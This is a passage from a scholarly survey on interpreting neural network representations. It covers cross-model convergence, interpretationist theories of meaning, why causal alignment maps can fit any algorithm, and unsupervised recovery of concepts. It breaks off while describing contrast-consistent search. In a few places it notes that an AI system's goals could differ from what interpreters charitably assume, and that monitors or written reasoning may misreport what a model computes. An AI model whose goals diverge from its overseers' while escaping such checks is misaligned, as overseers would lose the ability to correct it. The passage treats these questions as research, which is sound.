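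Even the agreement about neighbours is weaker than the trend suggests. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more items to choose from. On the original 1,024 items, a widely used vision model and a language model scored 0.135, so they agreed on between one and two of the ten neighbours. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, or about one neighbour in 125, which is still far above chance. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, didn't show this fall. Better language models had also tended to match vision models more closely, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

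With only 1,024 items, the nearest picture to a car may simply be the only other car. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall is therefore an effect of scale, because the test is stricter when the ten nearest items come from 15 million and are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that the score stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the number of items. But identical representations would agree at every scale, so the fall is still evidence against a single shared representation. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

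The theory of natural latents can explain at most part of why image and text models share only coarse structure. If we treat a picture and its caption as the two observations, a natural latent can contain only what we can recover from both. Most captions don't mention a car's pose, so the latent can't include it. If missing detail were the only cause, richer captions should have helped, but Koepke and colleagues found that they didn't produce fine-grained agreement. The difference may lie partly in what each kind of model learns to treat as similar.

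### What agreement says about meaning

Newman's objection applies again if researchers can choose the map between two models after seeing the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that convergence can become almost trivial on a finite sample if any linear map is allowed. Suppose each of 1,024 pictures has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Unless some of these vectors are linear combinations of others, a linear map can send them exactly onto any other 1,024 vectors, including random ones. The linear alignment that *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* cites against the octopus argument is therefore evidence only if the map also works on pairs that nobody used to fit it. Allowing only maps that preserve every distance would avoid the problem, but models of different widths would generally fail that test.

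*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. For a theory of meaning, what they converge to is the more important question. Landau and Keren argue that without a separate account of what fixes content, we could mistake a shared spurious correlation for a shared representation. Two networks that both respond to oaks and badly lit maples would agree perfectly and both be wrong about the maples. Networks often learn from similar pictures and text, so they could easily share such mistakes.

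If we already know what one model's states stand for, a close match with a second model is good evidence about what the second model's states stand for. If we don't know what either model's states stand for, we can at least use their agreement to find distinctions that both models make, such as between cars and trees, and these are sensible places to start looking for meanings. The tests so far depend on someone having matched each picture with its caption, and translating between models without such pairs is harder.

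## Meaning as the reading that best serves an interpreter

Every theory so far has left a choice that the network doesn't settle, such as which logic to read it in or which of a state's causes the state represents. Some philosophers think that no further fact would settle these choices, and that a meaning is part of a good interpretation. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person that observers can often guess reliably. On the second, which he calls interpretationism, it is more like having talent or style. Dennett, Frances Egan, Donald Davidson and David Lewis all give interpretation a central place in their theories, but they disagree about how much it explains and what makes an interpretation correct.

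### A gloss on the mathematics

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a theory of how people reach for objects, in which part of the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. Suppose the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), in centimetres. The difference, (20, 15), is how far the hand has to move. A sailor who is 10 miles east and 5 miles north of port could do the same subtraction to reach treasure 30 miles east and 20 miles north of port.

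In both cases, the inputs represent two vectors and the output represents their difference. Egan calls this mathematical content, and she calls content about hands and cups cognitive content. She thinks the mathematics, together with general facts about the environment, is enough to explain how people manage to grasp cups. Cognitive content belongs to an informal gloss that connects the theory to the ability the theory is meant to explain.

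Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, denies that any special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about. On this view, we choose how to describe what a state represents to suit our purposes. For example, a state in a frog's brain responds to flies, which are also food and small dark moving things. We might say it represents flies if we are studying the frog's place in its ecosystem, food if we are studying its survival, or small dark moving things if we want to know how it catches prey.

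The gloss also lets us speak of mistakes. In poor light, a shadow may put a visual mechanism into the state that an edge normally produces. The mechanism still computes the same function, but we say it misrepresents the shadow as an edge because we are trying to explain how the animal sees its surroundings.

In one of Egan's stories, a mechanism tracks edges on Earth, while an exact duplicate tracks shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. "Edgedow" is as legitimate a content as "edge", but the book sells badly on Earth because the term doesn't help readers who want to know how they see edges. Egan could likewise say that two identical networks, one trained on faces and the other on arrows, compute the same function but need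 different glosses.

This view suits trained networks because we know exactly what function they compute, but a list of weights doesn't explain much. The theory of reaching helps because we understand subtraction, but nobody has found such a compact description for most networks.

Mathematical content also requires an interpretation, since we can read an adder as a multiplier. Egan sees little point in asking whether neural structures really represent specific vectors, as long as the description captures how the causes are organised. Shagrir warns in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that if cognitive content helps to identify which computation a system performs, and that content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too, which contradicts Egan's view.

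Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, similarly doubt that she can be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Work on networks gives this doubt some support. Researchers often look for vehicles with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes each activation vector using a few active units out of a very large number. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of units it finds depends on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers have no principled way to pick the right number. They suggest judging each division into units by how well it helps researchers predict, intervene and understand causes.

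### Patterns worth betting on

Dennett (1991) gives interpretation a firmer basis in the world. *Real Patterns* starts with grids of 900 dots that show five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a grid takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

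For example, suppose the printer flips a random quarter of the dots. The most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits on average, so "five bars, with these exceptions" can still be shorter than 900 bits. If the printer flips half the dots, the exceptions alone take 900 bits and the pattern is gone.

Dennett thinks that beliefs are part of a pattern in behaviour. He illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. Anyone could predict the grid perfectly by repeatedly applying the rule to every cell. But someone who guessed that the grid was playing chess could predict its next move in their head, with a small risk of error, by asking what a good player would do.

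The comparison with networks isn't perfect, because running a network is often the easiest way to predict a single output. An interpretation becomes useful for predicting how the network will behave on thousands of inputs that nobody has tried.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. If both get rich, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the predictions take.

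### Beliefs and desires together

A single belief predicts very little on its own. For example, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. In the 1970s, Davidson called the problem of understanding a person from scratch "radical interpretation". In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that our evidence can't include detailed knowledge of what speakers believe, so we have to interpret their words and beliefs together.

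Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, sets a broader problem. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. We have to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the others, not how we would find out in practice. He proposes six constraints, of which two do most of the work for beliefs and desires:

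- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion. We should make allowances for mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the actions open to him, he takes one with the highest expected utility.

The other four mostly concern language. For example, the sentences Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.

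Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. If he thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and assigns a utility of −10 to getting soaked and −2 to carrying the umbrella, then taking it is rational, because leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.8 × −10 = −8. But taking it would be equally rational if he wanted to get soaked and thought that umbrellas attract rain. The principle of charity excludes the second reading, provided Karl has had the usual experience of umbrellas.

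Charity is risky when we want to check an AI system's goals. If we assume that the system has the goals it ought to have, we may explain away evidence that it doesn't. Lewis's allowance for training helps, but we must still assume that the system shares something like our basic values and ways of learning from evidence.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should interpret kinds of system, not isolated individuals. A certain state of a mass-produced calculator means that a particular number is in register 17. If one calculator has a fault that changes what this state does, the state keeps its meaning, because the best scheme for that model of calculator assigns it. Whatever the best scheme assigns is correct by definition. If several schemes tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict. They may also be indeterminate if it is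 unclear which kind he belongs to. A network's kind could easily be unclear, since it might include only exact copies or also every version that engineers have since retrained.

### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025) brings this project to AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A propositional attitude is an attitude such as belief or desire toward a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

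He therefore proposes thought logging, which would record a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead record only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

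Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone, while Lewis's has all the physical facts. Chalmers suggests a third version that starts from computational facts: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. These facts don't include attitudes, so we also need what he calls psychosemantics, a theory of which conditions give a state its content. Most such theories rely on information, use or both, and Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts like democracy, and use often leaves several answers open.

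Nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Chalmers thinks that partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are probably possible, and that networks would be a good place to test them. He assessed four existing methods as steps towards a log:

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: disrupt a run, then restore one part at a time to see which brings back the answer | Shows which states matter to the output | Handles one fact at a time; the facts it finds are fragile |
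| Probes | Can test for whole propositions, such as "there is a black disc on e4" | Need known right answers, and usually a new probe for each proposition |
| Sparse autoencoders | Can find concepts that nobody listed in advance | Mostly find concepts, not propositions |
| Chain of thought: read the reasoning a model writes out | Already consists of sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate or incomplete about the internal process |

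The fragility in the first row makes it hard to attribute beliefs to a model. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could say that the model believes the tower is in Rome, with exceptions, or that it has a narrower disposition to associate one phrase with another.

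Chalmers suggests that using the structure of propositions could make probes more flexible. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a third to work out which belonged together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". This is closer to a log, but it covers only the kinds of fact the researchers chose. None of the first three methods clearly extends to goals, which matter most for safety. Tools that describe activations in words raise the same questions about accuracy as written reasoning does.

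Chalmers proposes generalised attitudes for systems that may not have minds, since these attitudes don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This avoids the argument about whether machines have minds, but we still have to decide which attitudes to attribute.

### What is up to the observer

If meaning belongs to an interpretation, "the model believes p" seems to describe the observer as much as the model. Dennett replies that although an observer chooses which pattern to use, whether that pattern predicts the model's behavior isn't up to the observer. Astrologers, for example, find elaborate patterns in events, but those patterns don't predict events well enough for anyone to profit by betting on them.

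Suppose a chatbot identifies trees from photographs, and users sometimes suggest a name. One reading is that it believes what the picture shows, and another is that it believes the user. If every user in the tests suggested the right name, both readings predict the same answers. If a user then uploads a picture of a beech and calls it an oak, the first reading predicts "beech" and the second predicts "oak". The chatbot's answer determines whether a reading predicted correctly, regardless of which reading an observer chose.

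If the chatbot says "oak", the second reading predicted correctly, but so would a third, on which the chatbot believes the tree is a beech and wants to please the user. Asking about the same picture in another user's session, without suggesting a name, wouldn't separate these two readings, because both predict "beech" there. A better test is to probe the original run for the internal state that represents the species, then edit that state and see whether later answers change on questions the user has no opinion about. Lewis's interpreter can use this evidence, but Davidson's can't.

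Losing a single bet also doesn't refute a reading that allows for errors. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may have been right on other occasions when they disagreed. Suppose the first two readings of the chatbot give the same prediction on 900 of the next 1,000 questions, and 855 of those predictions are correct. On the other 100, each reading is right 50 times, with no pattern to which one is right. Both score 90.5%, and Dennett would say that no deeper fact makes one of them the correct account of the chatbot's beliefs.

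Davidson compares rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because the rival interpretations he has in mind can make different predictions. He grants that a closer look at the moments before Ella acts would favour one of them, but it would mean replacing a description in terms of beliefs with a far more laborious one. This is less of a drawback for a network, because researchers can record and change its internal states. If they found what decides between the picture and the user's suggestion, a longer description could be better than both readings. A tie like Dennett's is therefore possible for a network, but we should accept it only after examining those internal states.

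Predictive success is a good answer to the charge that any interpretation is acceptable, but it doesn't determine which outputs are errors. Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as different Turing machines, and so disagree about when it goes wrong. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is. For example, suppose a device adds two numbers but outputs 9 whenever the total is more than 9. One engineer calls it an adder that fails on large totals, and another says it correctly computes "the sum, up to 9". They would predict the same output for every input, but only the first would call the output for 7 + 5 an error.

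## Which limits on the mapping keep an assignment from being trivial?

The two engineers disagreed only about large totals because both matched the device's states to numbers in the same simple way. If we allowed any matching, a third engineer could call the adder a chess program. Every theory therefore has to limit the interpretation map, and this is the first point on which the theories differ. Odense and d'Avila Garcez want the map to be natural, Aaronson wants it to need little computation, and researchers who use distributed alignment search usually allow only rotations. The choice of limit is especially important for causal theories, because without one almost any assignment would pass their main test.

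### A perfect score for any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with any reversible map φ, whose inverse φ⁻¹ turns the swapped coordinates back into activations. They prove that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some such map gives an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, provided that:

- we can list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts and digital images
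- every input has its own hidden state in each layer, so no layer loses information about the input
- in each layer, every possible output has some hidden state that leads to it
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer
- the network gets the task right.

The hierarchical equality task illustrates how the proof works. If the four inputs are each 0 or 1, there are 16 possible cases, which we can number. Suppose a hidden layer has two units and a different state for each case. We choose φ to send the state for each case to its number repeated, such as (5, 5) for case 5, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Copying the first coordinate from case 12 into a run on case 5 gives (12, 5). No input produces this pair, so we can choose freely where φ⁻¹ sends it. The pair identifies both inputs,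 so we can work out the algorithm's output after the same swap. We then send (12, 5) to an unused hidden state from which the network gives the same output. Once we have done this for all 16 × 15 = 240 mixed pairs, the score is perfect.

This map is a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little more than states that lead to "yes" or "no". Aaronson raised the same objection to the claim that a waterfall plays chess.

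The theorem can fail to apply when a network discards information. The hand-built equality network is in the same hidden state whether its first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Suppose we try to align it with the algorithm that copies the first object, and we replace that object with a 1. The first pair should become (1, 0) in one case and (1, 1) in the other. These require different answers, but the network has to give the same answer in both cases because its hidden state is the same. Few real networks seem to discard information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly give every input its own state, if we ignore rounding, and they found no shared states in the small networks they checked.

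### What flexible maps achieved

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but constructing it requires perfect information about the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether gradient descent could learn good maps from examples. They used a reversible neural network for φ. Such a network has an exact inverse, and they could make it more complex by adding layers or width.

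On the equality task, rotations found the two equality variables in the first layer of a trained network but not in the third. With a ten-layer φ, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network computes the equalities. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

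The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small, because the hidden states do seem to contain the first object. Geiger and colleagues, in their account of computational explanation, write that even deep reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. That is true for this algorithm, but the networks did learn the maps for the algorithm that computes both equalities.

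The other task was indirect object identification. A language model should continue "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but a flexible map gave an IIA of 100% for untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. This result is stronger evidence against the method than the theorem is, because the map itself must have supplied most of the solution.

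The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map φ scored nearly 100% throughout training, and even before it started. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So the simplest map that works seems to reflect what the model has learned, even though the score of a complex map doesn't.

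### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps can still leave a great many answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) matched units to logic gates with plain cut-offs rather than learned maps, in networks small enough to list every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for perfect circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct output when everything else is deleted. The XOR network had 85 of them. For each one, they then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of its units, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

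Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network by swapping states. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂" and checks that only the first is true, while another computes "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁" and checks that either is true. They counted 56 formulas shallow enough for the network. They tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

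These counts ignore readings that only swap 0 and 1. The ambiguity comes partly from the choice of cut-off. Suppose a unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂, so its activation is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.15, the unit computes "x₁ or x₂"; with 0.45, "x₁"; and with 0.75, "x₁ and x₂". A reading remains possible if the later units can be assigned gates consistent with it.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

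Some of this excess is harmless. If two units do the same job, a circuit through one and a circuit through the other differ in where they place the computation but not in what the states mean. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without that agreement establishing where in the network each variable is. A unit that could mean either "x₁ or x₂" or "x₁ and x₂" is a more serious problem for a theory of meaning.

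Studies of language models disagree about which kind of excess is more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the analyst's choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results may be compatible, since a different method of analysis could identify a different computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

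### Allowing only linear maps

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, so we can read it with weighted sums. If it is true, we lose nothing by allowing only linear maps, and we exclude the table of 240 answers.

The hypothesis is plausible for three reasons. Each layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the layer before, so the network can easily use information that is represented linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable. And a network's representation of the Othello board looked non-linear until Nanda and colleagues found that it was linear when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

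In 2024 Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis in smaller networks, which were recurrent and trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, and linear maps can't separate the two. Sutter and colleagues add that it is hard to test the hypothesis with a method that assumes it. The accuracy of their linear maps followed the model's so closely that they were tempted to take this as support for the hypothesis, but they couldn't justify doing so formally, and the maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

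*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also be too permissive. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". An activation n controls this choice. It is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and the model answers "are" whenever n is above 0. The thought experiment then adds a neuron g that is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

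If we rotate these two coordinates by 45°, one of the new coordinates is (g + n)/√2. Copying it from a source run to a base run changes n to

n′ = (n_base + n_source + g_source − g_base) / 2

Suppose the base is "the man next to the counter" and the source is "the woman next to the counter". Then n′ = (−0.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the model answers "are". Exchanging the base and source gives n′ = −1.5, and the model answers "is". The subject's gender now seems to determine whether the verb is plural, although g does nothing in the model. The map converts a difference along a direction that distinguishes the inputs into a shift along an unrelated direction that changes the output.

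This claim is easy to refute, because the model also answers "is" for the woman without any swap. Checking the model's answer without a swap wouldn't help in a task it performs correctly. In experiments on trained models, the researchers found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter class, linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, but this wouldn't exclude the example above, because rotations preserve length.

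### Charging for complexity

We could instead allow any map but count its complexity against it. Researchers had already debated this for probes.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, such as 7 for every occurrence of "oak", and train the probe to predict these labels from the network's activations. The network can't have learned the labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and predicts the random labels with 70% accuracy, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is 4 points rather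 than 25, so its success is much weaker evidence about the network. In 2024 Arora and colleagues applied the idea to causal abstraction.

Other researchers plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured the number of bits needed to describe the probe together with its errors. All of these methods address the weakness the theorem relies on, because a table of answers needs a long description. They also allow non-linear maps where a network needs them.

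However, nobody has found a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. If a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 99%, the extra 9 points could come from information that the network stores non-linearly or from the map's own computation. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say that the debate about probes never resolved it. Penalizing complexity also doesn't rule out the parasite in the example, which needs only one rotation. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation of the XOR networks either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

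### Testing on new inputs

A table of answers is useless for inputs that aren't in it. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, the IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to judging whether a map reveals anything about the network.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem along similar lines. They accept that if we allow every map, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't find this absurd, because such a map in principle lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation has to predict new cases. An algorithm can do this only if new inputs put the right values into its variables, which is unlikely if the map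 has little to do with how the network works.

Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in a model, then used those variables to predict how the model would behave on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might face the same question in a different currency. The variables helped to predict behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

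Generalisation is probably the best single limit, because it tests interpretations on what most people use them for and doesn't require us to know in advance how networks encode information. However, the result depends on which inputs we hold back. The flexible maps generalised to new test examples but failed when the names were new. The parasite might pass even a strict test, since g distinguishes men from women in new sentences too. A failure can also be hard to interpret. If a map for "the same expression" works for faces but not for arrows, the map may be bad, or the network may have a variable that covers only faces.

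### Comparing with untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately didn't correct for the number of places they tested, a standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. A simple probe, given the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, could predict with better than trivial accuracy whether a review was positive. This is unsurprising, because random weights still pass on information about the words.

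The remedy is to run the same analysis on a trained network and on copies with random weights, and to trust only the difference between the results. This test would have caught the perfect scores on the untrained Pythia models. It takes little compute and works for probes, circuits and alignment maps. We can also randomise only some layers, to find out where a result comes from, or compare against a partly trained copy.

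*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless calls this a low bar. If a complex map scores 100% on both networks, the comparison reveals a problem with the map but not whether the trained network computes the variable, which it may well do. If a simple map scores much higher on the trained network, training has made a difference, but several algorithms could still fit that difference equally well. A parasite might also pass, because the direction that controls "is" and "are" exists only after the model has learned grammar.

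### Combining several tests

No single limit excludes everything it should, so several researchers recommend combining them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why some combinations work better than others. Many explanations can fit because we have too little evidence, in which case it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to linear ones. But if the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on their own, we need to run more tests on it.

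Suppose units A and B both detect oaks, and the network answers "oak" if either is active. Deleting either unit alone doesn't change the output. "A detects oaks" and "B detects oaks" are equally simple, and each explains the output when the other unit is deleted, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. But deleting both units shows that the network uses them as substitutes.

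Changing g and n separately, instead of through their combination, also exposes the parasite, because the verb responds to n and never to g. This is harder in a trained model because we first have to find the two directions, and Sutter and colleagues admit that it isn't easy to define when two directions work independently.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines three safeguards against contrived maps. Each variable of the simpler model must have its own group of variables in the original, the test penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and the experimenter intervenes on several variables at once. According to the paper, these safeguards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

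Adding criteria can also leave us with no explanation that meets them all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that a circuit should be consistent across inputs for the same task and specific to that task. In the language models it studied, circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. The right units of explanation may lie somewhere between the two, or the models may have no single mechanism for the task.

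### Whether we need a single answer

Some researchers think we should stop looking for a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of a network could differ in the same way. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets us predict and control the network.

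The same idea settled part of an earlier dispute. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping part of a state can change a network's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a false picture of how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such a swap still predicts and controls the output, so the explanation serves their purpose.

Doing without a unique explanation is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less so for someone who wants to know what its states mean. The XOR network has only four noise-free inputs, and every perfect explanation predicts all four outputs, so no further test could distinguish them and we might as well choose the most convenient. In a larger network, two explanations can agree on every test we have run and disagree about the next input. If an engineer attaches a safety monitor to a unit that means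 "dangerous request" under one explanation and "request that mentions weapons" under another, it matters which is right. We can do without uniqueness only where the explanations that pass our tests also agree about the cases we care about.

### An experiment to compare the limits

The proposed limits lead to different predictions, so we can test them against each other on networks whose algorithm we know. Suppose we build 50 networks by hand that solve the equality task by computing both equalities, and 50 that solve it another way. We add 100 copies with random weights. For every network, we fit rotations, other linear maps and reversible maps of various depths to both algorithms, using half of the objects. We then fix the maps and measure their IIA on the other half.

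A good limit should accept the algorithm we built in and reject its rival:

- If linearity is enough, rotations should reject the rival even for familiar objects.
- If generalisation is what matters, deep maps should accept the rival for familiar objects and reject it for new ones.
- If parasites are common, even rotations should often accept the rival for new objects, until we change the directions they combine one at a time.

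Trained networks would be a less reliable standard than hand-built ones, because training a network to match a chosen algorithm under swaps doesn't prevent it from matching another one too. The results from hand-built networks would also have to hold for larger networks. Geiger and colleagues would take the rejection of a rival algorithm as evidence that the rival explains less, not that the network fails to implement it.

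Whichever limit we adopted, we could still swap the labels "same" and "different" in both intermediate variables, just as limiting computation couldn't distinguish AND from OR.

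## Can meanings be recovered without labels or prior concepts?

Someone who can see the objects can learn from just a few examples which state means "same" and which means "different". But this method needs good labels, which aren't always available. People can't reliably label answers to questions that a model handles better than they do, and they don't know in advance which concepts a network has formed. Researchers have therefore tried to recover meanings from unlabelled data.

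### Factors that the data can't separate

Suppose a program draws pictures of trees from two independently chosen numbers, the height of the tree and the brightness of the light. We want a network to learn a disentangled representation of the pictures, in which height affects one coordinate and brightness affects another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from the pictures alone, however many there are.

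The simplest case uses a rotation. Let the height z₁ and the brightness z₂ each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then a and b are also independent and standard normal. A second program could choose a and b at random, compute the corresponding z₁ and z₂, and draw the picture. Each picture is equally likely under both programs. But if the tree grows and the light stays the same, a and b both change. A representation that separates height from brightness therefore mixes a and b, and we can't tell from the pictures whether the program started from z₁ and z₂ or from a and b.

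The general proof extends this to any independent factors with continuous distributions:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

For example, a tree at the 84th percentile for height and the 50th for brightness has normal values of about 1 and 0. The rotation above turns both values into 0.71, so the tree is at about the 76th percentile on both new factors. The evidence stays the same even though the meanings change, as with Putnam's reshuffled tree names.

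Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have extra structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To see whether existing methods did this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of pictures, using six methods and 50 random seeds. They knew the true factors behind the pictures and scored how well each model separated them. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

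Some runs did well, but the researchers couldn't find a reliable way to identify them without labels, so the methods are of little use to someone who has none. When they chose settings on one dataset where the factors were known and used them on another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials. Most of the pictures were simple and artificial, so the study doesn't show that every method would fail on richer data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) suggests using a few labels or some weaker form of supervision.

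### A search for truth

For a language model, we might settle for recovering a single meaning, "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues tried this with contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the last word no longer separates them.
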